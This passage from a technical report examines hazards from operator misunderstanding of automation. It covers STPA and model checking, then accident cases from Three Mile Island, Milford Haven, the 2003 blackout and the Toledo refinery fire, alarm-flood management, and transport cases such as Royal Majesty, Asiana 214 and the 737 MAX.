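### Process models as a source of hazards

Formal comparison requires logic that is already written down. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, can start earlier, when the designers know only who or what will control the system. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) treats safety as a problem of control. Every controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a *process model*, its beliefs or stored data about the current state of what it controls. An operator's process model is part of what this report calls a mental model. If a process model is wrong, an accident can happen even when every component works as designed.

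*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that lands on legs. The legs vibrate as they unfold, the sensors register this as a touchdown, and the computer shuts off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air. The computer's model of the craft's state is wrong, and no operator is involved.

The method's standard manual, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), sets out four steps for an STPA. The analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to them. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways a control action can be unsafe: the controller fails to give a necessary command, gives an unsafe one, gives a command too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

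For the MD-88, one unsafe control action would be "the pilot sets a climb rate while the autopilot is levelling off". The analysts would then ask why a competent pilot might do that. The pilot may believe that capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude, or the mode may have changed too recently for anyone to notice. They would also ask about things Rushby's table omits, such as what pilots learn in training and whether air traffic control might request a faster climb at that moment. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, adapted STPA to such questions and tried it on the Boeing 777 autopilot. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, extended STPA to explain why an unsafe action can look appropriate to the person taking it.

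The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows why STPA's wider scope is useful. Operators were warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene after maintenance. They thought it was heating too slowly and added heat. The displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and the reactor had too few sensors to detect hot spots. Everyone involved, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. That had once been true, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. When liquid rose too high in a separation vessel, an automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep the liquid out of the flare. The system worked as intended, but closing the outlet trapped the gas produced by the reaction. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

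A state-machine comparison would probably have missed the reaction at Moerdijk. Designers who believed it was impossible would have left it out of the machine's model, and the operators' model would have left it out too, so the two would have agreed. In STPA, analysts ask what each belief rests on and what feedback would correct it if it were false. But Leveson's account of Moerdijk is also retrospective, and analysts who shared the designers' belief might not have thought to question it. She acknowledges that there are very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, the process industry's usual hazard study. In many published comparisons, the STPA team was inexperienced.

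STPA's weakness is that it relies on people to do the searching, and they can easily overlook a sequence of four ordinary events. Leveson and Palmer's hand analysis, which predates STPA, did not report the altitude-hold mismatch in their own repair. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. STPA and model checking work well in sequence. STPA can identify which beliefs matter and what feedback they depend on, and a model checker can then test every order of events in the part of the logic where those beliefs might be wrong.

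### What an exhaustive search leaves out

The search is exhaustive only over what the analyst wrote down. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, say the technique proves things about an "appropriately scaled model" of a system. Rushby said he had no idea whether his specification matched the real MD-88 autopilot. He was looking for possible surprises and did not claim to prove there were none. A rough model is often good enough for finding surprises, because an engineer can check each suspicious sequence against the real aircraft, but finding none in a rough model is much weaker evidence that the aircraft has none.

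The number of states is another limit. Rushby's examples had between 7 and 14 states, counting the mental model. Every additional on/off setting doubles the number of possible combinations, so 20 settings give about a million and 40 about a trillion. Rushby reported that programs of the time routinely searched tens of millions of states, and many more with symbolic methods that handle large sets of states at once. Analysts also reduce the count by simplifying the model, for example by replacing an exact altitude with "near the target", but this removes the timing on which the captain's error depended. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with a simulation that represents time, so that each can make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

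The pilot's mental model is harder to get right than the model of the machine. Rushby used a plausible mental model and argued that a design that violates natural expectations is worth fixing whether or not a particular pilot holds them. That is reasonable for finding faults, but a design that suits one plausible model may still surprise a pilot with another. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a proposal to build mental models from questionnaires and refine them until the analyst finds the smallest safe one, but it concludes that getting an accurate model from an operator remains a challenge. Records of what operators do may not help much either. A pilot who believes that capture stays armed until the target altitude and one who knows it doesn't will fly identically unless one of them touches the wheel while levelling off, so the records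 would have the least data on the situations in which the difference matters.

Even an accurate mental model covers only part of the operator's thinking. Rushby noted that the method can't detect when a pilot fails to recall the right model or has too much to attend to. Investigators have found mode confusion in real accidents, but often together with fatigue, distraction or poor communication, which a table of modes doesn't include.

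A learned controller may have no list of modes, which is a more basic difficulty. Suppose a neural network sets the drain valve from forty sensor readings. Its behaviour may change gradually in one range of readings and abruptly in another, and nobody can write out its transitions by inspecting it. Analysts can still check the ordinary software that switches the network on, limits its commands and returns control to the operator. They can model the network as able to issue any command at any time, much as Rushby let events occur in physically impossible orders. If that software can't reach an error state even then, it won't reach one with the real network, provided that the rest of the model is right.

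This establishes that the operator can know who is in control and what limits apply, but not what the network will do within those limits. STPA doesn't need a list of modes, so analysts can apply it to the same valve and ask what would happen if the network opened it too early or held it open too long. Explaining why the network might do so is harder than with conventional software, where the process model may be a few named variables that an engineer can read.

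## Accident reports from a reactor, refineries and a power grid

A model checker can find only the misunderstandings that its models can represent. Accident investigators start with a misunderstanding that has already done harm and work backwards, using control-system logs, recorded phone calls, damaged equipment and interviews. They can often reconstruct to the minute what a machine was doing, what its displays showed and how the operators interpreted them. Accident reports are therefore very good evidence of how a misunderstanding develops.

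Accident reports are poor evidence of how often the same design works. Suppose investigators look into ten vessels that overflowed and find that eight had no display comparing inflow with outflow. If 80 of 100 similar vessels lack the display, then 8 of the 80 without it overflowed and 2 of the 20 with it, which is the same rate. If only 20 of the 100 lack it, then 8 of the 20 without it overflowed and 2 of the 80 with it, so vessels without the display overflowed 16 times as often. The ten accident reports would read the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, investigators need to know how many vessels with and without the display did not overflow, and they seldom do.

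GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by the US Congress's audit office, compared eight investigations of the reactor accident and found that most attributed the accident to a combination of equipment malfunctions, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures. That agreement makes the explanation more credible, but it covers only one accident.

Investigators also know the outcome, which exposes them to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once one knows what happened. Someone who knows which valve stuck will search the log for signs of a stuck valve and find them. The operators had the same signs mixed in with hundreds of others, most of which had innocent explanations. Hindsight can also affect claims that the operators could have prevented an accident if they had noticed a particular sign. Closing the valve would have stopped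 the flow, but it remains unclear whether a competent crew would have noticed the problem. It helps to ask what else was on the displays at the time, and how often the same reading had appeared when nothing was wrong.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The misleading lamp at Three Mile Island was a safety improvement. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the relief valve had stuck open about a year earlier, and that the plant installed the lamp afterward. The plant had learned that operators needed to know whether this valve was open, but it wired the lamp to show the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

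On 28 March 1979 the valve stuck open again, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours while the lamp stayed dark. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, the tank below the valve. It was high, partly because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. The operators concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. The dark lamp and the high level both fitted their belief that the valve was closed and the system full, which must have made that belief harder to give up.

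The operators could have detected the boiling from the temperature and pressure, because water at a given pressure boils at a known temperature. But the commission found that they had no specific training on the dangers of boiling in the core. The plant's owner believed that boiling had also occurred in the earlier incident, yet it had not emphasised the hazard to the operators. A lamp wired to the valve itself would probably have led them to close the backup valve, which is how the leak eventually ended, but they would still not have known what a high pressuriser level could mean.

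### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators shut down every unit of the neighbouring cracking plant except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours later, an explosion injured 26 people. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, traces the explosion to a vessel that kept receiving liquid while its outlet valve was shut. The control system showed the valve as open.

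The vessel was the debutaniser, a column that separates butane from heavier liquids. Once it was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare. A drum on that line was supposed to catch liquid before it reached the flare. Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, notes that the site had replaced the drum's fast automatic pump-out with a slow one years earlier, to save hydrocarbons. The drum overfilled, a corroded pipe at its outlet broke, and 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited.

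The operators were trying to restart a compressor and keep the cracker running, and 275 alarms came in during the last 11 minutes. Their displays showed parts of the process but gave no overview, so no screen compared what was entering the debutaniser with what was leaving it. That comparison is a *mass balance*:

accumulation = inflow − outflow

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 tonnes of liquid an hour enter the vessel, 20 leave from the top as vapour, and 40 should leave through the valve at the bottom. Normally, 60 − 20 − 40 = 0, and the contents stay constant. With the valve shut, the vessel gains 60 − 20 − 0 = 40 tonnes an hour, so one with room for another 20 tonnes fills in half an hour. After five minutes the display would already show that over 3 tonnes more had entered than left. The calculation doesn't use the valve's reported position, so a false "open" reading cannot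 affect it.

The calculation depends on the accuracy of the flow meters. If each meter may be wrong by 2% of its reading, the result could be out by up to 1.6 tonnes an hour (1.2 for the inflow and 0.4 for the vapour). That error is too small to hide an imbalance of 40 tonnes an hour, but it could hide one of 1 tonne an hour. Flows also fluctuate during an upset, so the display would need to average them over several minutes.

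Without such a display, an operator would have had to suspect this vessel, find the flow readings, and subtract them while an alarm arrived every 2.4 seconds. Marsh recommends overview displays that include mass and heat balances, and researchers have since used simulators to test displays built around such balances.

### The North American blackout, 2003

The operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had the opposite problem on 14 August 2003. Their alarms stopped, and they took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong. The company's computers were supposed to raise an alarm whenever a circuit breaker changed state or a measurement passed its limit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes how the alarm program stalled while processing an event. New data then piled up until the program's input buffers overflowed.

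| Time | In the computers or on the grid | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| About 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | Alarms stop. A log entry at 14:14 mentions this, but the operator may have added it later |
| 14:20–14:25 | Some remote terminals in substations stop working | Operators hear about them by phone |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line trips and reconnects | A neighbouring utility reports it, but the operator dismisses the report |
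| 14:41–14:54 | The main server fails. The stalled program moves to the backup server, which also fails | Screens that normally refresh every 1 to 3 seconds take up to 59 |
| 15:05 | A second high-voltage line hits a tree and fails | No alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarm program stays frozen | Nobody tells the operators |
| 15:32 | A third line hits a tree and fails | No alarm |
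| 15:41 | The line that tripped at 14:27 fails for good | No alarm |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells IT staff that the alarms are not working |

An alarm system that has stalled is as silent as one monitoring a healthy grid, so the operators could learn nothing from the silence unless they knew that the program was running. Norman's example of the captain who rarely answered callouts involves the same ambiguity. The paper charts in the control room were no more reliable. The paper kept scrolling while the pens repeated the last valid measurement, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed the flat lines.

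When each server failed, it automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the operators. After the restart at 15:08, a diagnostic check confirmed that all the expected programs were running. The IT staff took that to mean the problem was solved and did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

A timer that only checks whether a program is running might therefore have missed this fault, as the diagnostic did. A safer check would send a harmless test alarm through the whole system every few minutes and use a separate device to warn the operators if the alarm didn't appear on their screens. The restart protocol could require the same test and have an operator confirm the result before IT staff close the job.

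Operators also had evidence from outside, as the neighbouring utility, a nuclear plant and two regional grid coordinators all phoned about lines that had tripped or might be overloaded. The report gathers into a few pages calls that came in over an hour and a half, so it is easy to judge the operators unfairly. But when the neighbouring utility reported the 14:27 trip, its account contradicted the operator's own screens, and the operator did not follow up the discrepancy. This criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, because either the account or the screens had to be wrong, whatever happened later.

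Midwest ISO, one of the coordinators, had working alarms but still missed the trips. Its alarms identified the breaker but not its line, so staff had to look up the line separately.

The blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The newspaper's later *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented it by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. That would probably have worked technically, but operators would have had to cut off customers deliberately while believing that nothing much was wrong.

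Investigators choose what to count as a cause. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the North American grid's reliability organisation, blames decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. This makes sense for a body that wants companies to trim their trees and follow its rules, but a designer who considered only those causes would miss a fault in the interface that would mislead even a careful company.

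### BP-Husky Toledo, 2022

On 20 September 2022 a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two operators, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) follows the events from a leak early that morning, which led the refinery to shut down several units. One tower kept running on vapour only, and a bypass line was open from it to a drum that held fuel gas for the furnaces and boilers.

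Late in the afternoon another drum began to overfill with naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol. At 5:41 p.m. an operator in the control room opened a valve to make room, which sent the naphtha to the tower. The naphtha filled the tower, ran through the bypass and began to fill the fuel gas drum. The control-room operators could see the drum filling but did not realise where the liquid was coming from. They told the outside operators to drain the drum as fast as they could. The two brothers released the liquid onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire at 6:46 p.m. In announcing the report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) said that the brothers may have believed the liquid was a mixture of water and amine, a chemical that refineries use to clean gas.

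The drum had two level instruments, which gave different readings. One used radar and read 100% once the liquid had risen past the top of its six-foot range. The other calculated the level from the pressure of the liquid and stuck at about 65%. That reading may have been a clue that the range was full. Naphtha weighs roughly two-thirds as much as water, so if engineers had set the instrument up for a water-based liquid, it would read about 65% when its range was full of naphtha. The operators had no time to work this out.

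Nobody had told the operators that the readings on another gauge now meant something different. The gauge measured water at the bottom of the drum that later overfilled with naphtha. Water used to spill into the naphtha outlet when the gauge read 100%, but after an overhaul earlier that year it spilled at 69%. The change was an accidental result of other work, and by autumn it had made the operators' mental model from that spring incorrect.

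From about 7 a.m. until the fire, the operators were in an *alarm flood*, meaning alarms arrived faster than they could respond. The usual threshold is ten alarms in ten minutes. The 3,712 alarms over twelve hours averaged about 52 every ten minutes.

| Period | Alarms | Average per ten minutes | One alarm every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold for a flood | | 10 | 60 seconds |
| Toledo, the day before the fire | 9.5 an hour | 1.6 | 6 minutes |
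| Toledo, nearly 12 hours up to the fire | 3,712 | 52 | 12 seconds |
| Toledo, 5:30 to 6:45 p.m. | 765 | 102 | 6 seconds |
| Toledo, busiest ten minutes of the evening | 281 | 281 | 2 seconds |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 275 | 250 | 2.4 seconds |

The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. In the refinery's hazard studies, this alarm and the operator's response to it counted as a safeguard. The alarm was colour-coded as high priority, but a control-room operator did not radio the outside operators until 6:17, after a second, higher-level alarm. In the meantime, 55 alarms came in. One operator later recalled "feeling very overwhelmed".

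The most frequent alarm that evening was labelled "High Flow from Coker Gas Plant to Fuel Gas Mix Drum", which practically identifies the source of the liquid. At 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. The investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the naphtha valve stayed open until 7:04. The label's meaning was harder to see in the control room than it is in hindsight. The alarm was one of 203 different alarms between 5:30 and 6:45, it came from a meter that normally measured gas, and an alarm that repeats every few seconds looks a lot like a faulty one.

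The report also gives alarm rates for other periods, which is unusual for an accident report. In July 2022, when the refinery was restarting after the overhaul, the same control desk was in flood for 13% of the time, or nearly 100 hours, and nobody died. Those floods were probably much milder, since the average was 31 alarms an hour, compared with 255 on the day of the fire. Naphtha had also overflowed into the same drum in 2019, but staff drained it to closed systems and the sewer, and no vapour cloud formed. So neither alarm floods nor overflows usually end in a fire. The missed and late responses are good evidence for the report's claim that the flood contributed, but the report does not establish how much the flood raised the odds of a fire.

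The refinery investigated the 2019 overflow using a method called Five Whys, in which investigators repeatedly ask why the previous step happened. The investigation led to two actions to stop a pipe system from plugging with ice-like solids, but none to keep naphtha out of the drum. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blames the method, which tends to follow a single chain of causes and leave out the rest. As a result, nobody had effectively told the control-room operators that naphtha could enter the drum by this route.

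### Alarm management

Process plants have three main guides to alarm design. EEMUA 191 comes from an association of plant owners, ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682 is the international standard, which largely follows ISA-18.2. Their basic rule is that an alarm marks an abnormal condition that needs a timely response from the operator. A message that needs no response belongs in a log. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm would even move to another system if the operator's only task is to pass the information on.

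To apply this rule to an existing plant, engineers go through its alarms one at a time and write down each alarm's cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the correct response and the time available. This process, called *rationalisation*, removes alarms for which nobody can name a response and prioritises the rest by how serious the consequence is and how soon it would follow. Priorities help an operator choose among a handful of alarms, but they help much less when alarms arrive every few seconds, as the seven-minute delay at Toledo shows.

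Many of the alarms in a flood are repeats, which have simple technical remedies. With a *deadband*, a high-level alarm might sound at 80% and not reset until the level falls to 75%, so a level wobbling between 79% and 81% sets it off once instead of at every crossing. A *delay* makes the alarm wait a few seconds before sounding, in case the reading returns to normal by itself.

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that fuller use of these techniques would have made the alarm flood at Toledo more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. This seems optimistic given the board's own figures. Six alarms accounted for 47% of the 765 that sounded between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. If each of the six had sounded only once, about 410 alarms would have remained, or 55 every ten minutes. If all 203 different alarms had sounded only once, the rate would still have been 27 every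 ten minutes, nearly three times the threshold.

A bigger reduction in alarms requires *suppression by plant state*. When a compressor trips, its low-flow and low-pressure alarms follow automatically and add no information, so the control system can suppress them and show a single alarm for the trip. It can also change an alarm's limit or priority to suit what the equipment is doing.

ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. One percent of 30 days is 7.2 hours, so an operator could face a flood for almost a whole shift without the plant missing the target. Toledo's desk met the standard's targets in most months of 2022, and on the day before the fire it was in flood for only one ten-minute period. ISA-18.2 also calls for plants to record the number of floods and the length, total and peak rate of each, but it sets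 no targets for these measures, and the Board asked the society to add some.

EEMUA 191 describes 20 to 100 alarms in the ten minutes after an upset as "hard to cope with", and warns that with more than 100 the operator will very likely stop using the alarm system. If each of Toledo's alarms had sounded only once, the evening would have moved from the worst category to the second worst. All these limits are rules of thumb, and the number of alarms a person can handle varies with the plant and the person. The limits also count every alarm equally, although ten alarms with one obvious cause are easier to deal with than three that contradict each other.

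### When suppression hides the signal

An alarm that is useless in most upsets may matter in the next one, as it did at Toledo. At about 6:06 p.m., while the tower was filling with naphtha, an operator *shelved* its two high-level alarms. Operators shelve alarms they already know about, to remove them from the active list for a limited time. The liquid in the fuel gas drum came from this tower, and the drum's own alarm sounded four minutes after the operator shelved the tower's alarms.

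Automatic alarm suppression could have done the same thing. The tower was supposed to contain only vapour that day, so an engineer might reasonably have programmed the system to ignore the liquid-level alarms in that state.

Defenders of suppression can answer that a flood of unsuppressed alarms also hides signals. At Toledo, the high-flow alarm sounded more often than any other and apparently changed nothing. Plants can also forbid shelving for critical alarms, bring shelved alarms back after a set time, and suppress only alarms whose absence could not create a hazard. Alarm logic that takes account of the plant's state can also make an alarm more prominent. If a tower should hold only vapour, any liquid in it is abnormal, so the logic could lower the alarm limit and raise the alarm's priority.

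This reply is convincing for repeated alarms and for the predictable consequences of a known trip. It is weaker for a combination of faults that nobody foresaw, because engineers decide in advance which alarms are irrelevant in each state. The FirstEnergy case adds the condition that operators need a visible list of suppressed alarms and the reasons for suppressing them, because a suppressed alarm otherwise looks exactly like a healthy reading.

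### What the refinery changed

BP sold its share of the refinery in February 2023, and the new owner, Ohio Refining Company, issued a new alarm policy that June. The policy allowed alarms to be suppressed automatically after a major trip, but it still measured alarm floods only as a percentage of each month. In June 2024, the Board recommended that the company adopt EEMUA's limits for the period after an upset and analyse each flood separately.

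According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the company then revised the policy and began measuring alarm floods daily as well as monthly. It also records each time a control desk exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The refinery's process control team reviews each case, decides on a remedy and closes the entry. The company has also been rationalising its alarms, and according to the summary this has significantly improved the situation at the desk that was flooded in 2022. The Board accepted these measures as sufficient in December 2024.

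The summary gives no alarm rates from before or after the changes. Rates from ordinary days would be weak evidence anyway, because that desk averaged fewer than ten alarms an hour on the day before the fire. A better test would be to replay the recorded data from 20 September 2022 through the new alarm settings and count how many alarms remain. The Board also told the company to install engineered protection against overfilling that would not depend solely on an operator noticing and responding in time.

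## Accident reports from aircraft, ships and trains

The operators at Toledo had more alarms than they could read. In each of the five transport cases below, the crew lacked one particular fact about what the machine was doing, and the kind of fact was different in each case.

| Type of hidden state | Case | What the crew believed | What the machine was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent fallback to a degraded mode | *Royal Majesty*, 1995 | Satellites were fixing the ship's position | Estimating position from heading and speed |
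| A mode that withdraws a protection | Asiana 214, 2013 | The autothrottle would maintain the airspeed | Leaving the engines at idle |
| An undisclosed function | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | In the first crash, that no system on board would keep pushing the nose down | Pushing the nose down because of one faulty sensor |
| Unclear ownership of a control | USS *John S. McCain*, 2017 | The steering had failed | Taking steering commands from another station |
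| A display cut off from its data | Cambrian Coast line, 2017 | Trains were receiving their temporary speed limits | Sending trains no temporary limits |

Nobody died on the *Royal Majesty* or the Cambrian line. The other three cases killed 359 people.

### Royal Majesty, 1995

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About an hour into the voyage the receiver's antenna cable came loose, and the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position from the last known one, the ship's heading and its speed. The autopilot could no longer correct for wind and current. About 33 hours later the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was.

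The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how the receiver signalled its switch to dead reckoning. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and from then on its small screen showed "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning). The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the watch officer sat, and the console's display did not change. The receiver also had a switch for triggering an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

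The officers knew what the letters meant, and they read the ship's coordinates from that screen every hour to plot them on a chart. Nobody noticed the letters in about 33 readings. If each reading had given an independent 10% chance of spotting them, the chance of missing them every time would have been 0.9³³, or about 3%. Either the letters were much harder to notice than that, or the readings weren't independent. The second seems likely, because someone who has learned to look only at the numbers will probably do so every hour.

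The autopilot had a safeguard against bad positions. It kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver had fallen back, both devices were doing the same sum with the same compass and speed log:

receiver's position = last satellite position + logged travel

autopilot's position = last satellite position + logged travel

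The difference stayed near zero however far the ship drifted. An average drift of half a knot over 33 hours is enough to produce the 17-mile error. The officers had come to rely on this alarm, because earlier GPS problems had usually set it off.

The equipment could have detected the fallback in two ways. First, the receiver marked its dead-reckoning positions as invalid. Its maker, Raytheon, assumed that any device using the data would check for that mark. STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to do so, because its designers expected a receiver without satellite signals to send blank fields or stop transmitting. The industry's message standard had no agreed way to indicate that a GPS receiver was using dead reckoning. Second, the ship carried a Loran-C receiver, which works out position from radio stations on land. It showed the correct position at the grounding site, but the autopilot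 could use only one receiver at a time and did not compare their positions.

There is also a strong case that the crew were at fault. The chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and did not confirm it by eye. The echo probably came from a different buoy, well to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. When lookouts reported unexpected red lights and then blue and white water ahead, the second officer took no action. The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of 0 metres. At the usual 3 metres, it might have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

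The NTSB's statement of probable cause cited the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's inaction, and failures in the company's training and the design of the bridge system. The company had bought no formal training from STN Atlas, and the second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job. His conduct helps explain why the ship hit the shoal that evening, but not why three watch officers and the master all missed the fallback for a day and a half.

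The NTSB asked Raytheon for alarms that continue until someone silences them, and asked STN Atlas to build systems that compare several receivers. STN Atlas took steps to update its message software and to keep receivers that can fall back on dead reckoning off its system. Engineers could test the change by unplugging an antenna. Investigators used a similar test on the old equipment to confirm what had happened. There seems to be no published test of whether watch officers notice a lost signal on the newer systems.

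### Asiana 214, 2013

A Boeing 777's autothrottle normally adjusts the engines to maintain the speed the pilots have selected. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. The altitude set in the autopilot was above the aircraft, so the autopilot started a climb instead. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change.

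At 500 feet the engines were at idle, the airspeed was falling quickly, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700, a rate that would bring it to the ground in 25 seconds. The airspeed at that moment was 137 knots, exactly right for the approach, so a glance at it would have suggested that the autothrottle was working. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

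Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explains that in older models a pilot who wanted to adjust the thrust briefly had to disengage the autothrottle first. Boeing designed HOLD so that the pilot could override the autothrottle by moving the levers. The 777's autothrottle can normally engage by itself if the speed gets too low, but not from HOLD. A pilot who had learned the general rule would therefore have a mental model that was right nearly all the time. In Degani and Heymann's terms this is an augmenting state, because the pilot expects the autothrottle to engage and it won't. The name "HOLD" could also easily suggest that the system is holding the speed.

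The aircraft's computers could have detected the problem from the selected speed, actual speed, height, thrust and autothrottle mode, without any information about what the pilots believed. They could have issued a warning when the aircraft was close to the ground and below the selected speed, with the engines at idle and the autothrottle on but not controlling speed. Another piece of hidden logic also mattered. The NTSB's slides on the accident, *Operational Factors*, note that the autothrottle would have resumed control of the speed if the pilots had switched off both flight directors (the guidance cues on their displays) at the same time.

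Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed and to abandon the landing. But as KQED reported, the airline also argued that the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough, that Boeing should have designed it to do so, and that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Boeing denied that the design had contributed to the accident and pointed to more than 55 million safe landings with the system. Accident reports usually lack such figures, but the relevant one is how often the autothrottle was in HOLD near the ground while the pilots expected it to maintain speed, and nobody seems to have counted that.

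The NTSB listed only the crew's actions in its probable cause. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately, as the first contributing factor. Global News' *NTSB* called it unusual for the board to fault the system's complexity. Board member Robert Sumwalt, a former airline pilot, noted at the board's hearing that the autothrottle had confused other pilots too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014).

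Much of the remedy was training. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety News* (2014), one of the board's 27 recommendations was to require Boeing to teach 777 pilots more about the autothrottle's modes and automatic engagement. The NTSB (2014) also asked Asiana to reinforce its callouts, in which pilots say aloud what they have changed on the autopilot panel. A callout makes a new setting part of the crew's common ground, but it can't help with an automatic change that nobody has noticed. A direct test would put retrained crews through the same approach in a simulator and count how many notice HOLD, but no results from such a test appear to be public.

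### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The Asiana pilots could have read the autothrottle's mode on their displays, but the pilots of the Lion Air 737 MAX that took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 had no indication of MCAS, and their manuals did not mention it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure, and 346 people died in the two accidents.

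MCAS read one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail. If a pilot used the trim switches to raise the nose, MCAS stopped, then started again five seconds later. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. Meanwhile the control column was shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The crew worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed.

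On the Lion Air flight, the two sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees. The aircraft could have detected the fault by subtracting one reading from the other, but Boeing had programmed MCAS to use only one sensor.

Emails between the developers and the regulator, which Skraaning and colleagues reproduce, show that Boeing hid MCAS deliberately. Boeing argued that pilots did not need to recognise MCAS because they already had a procedure for a tail that moves when it shouldn't, which was to switch off the electric trim. An earlier flight gives this argument some support. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the trim and landed safely. However, that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit who was free to think about the problem.

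The Ethiopian crash suggests that disclosure was necessary but not enough. By then Boeing had told airlines about the failure, and the crew switched off the electric trim. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand, so they switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Indonesia's investigators criticised MCAS's reliance on one sensor, the missing guidance and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. They also found faults in maintenance and crew performance. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB, which had also criticised Boeing's assumptions, objected that the Ethiopian report did not deal adequately with the crew's performance. The two sides disagreed about how much the pilots had contributed, but both accepted that MCAS had to change.

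The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The manuals describe it, and pilots have to practise the failures in a simulator. Regulators flew the modified aircraft, and airline pilots from several countries tried the new training in simulators. Of the five remedies, this one has been tested most thoroughly with the people who have to use it, though the tests covered failures that everyone already expected.

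### USS John S. McCain, 2017

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* was approaching the Singapore Strait. The helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, so the captain ordered the sailor at the next station to take over the speed. The crew used touch screens to transfer controls between stations, and by mistake they transferred the steering too. The helmsman found that the wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering.

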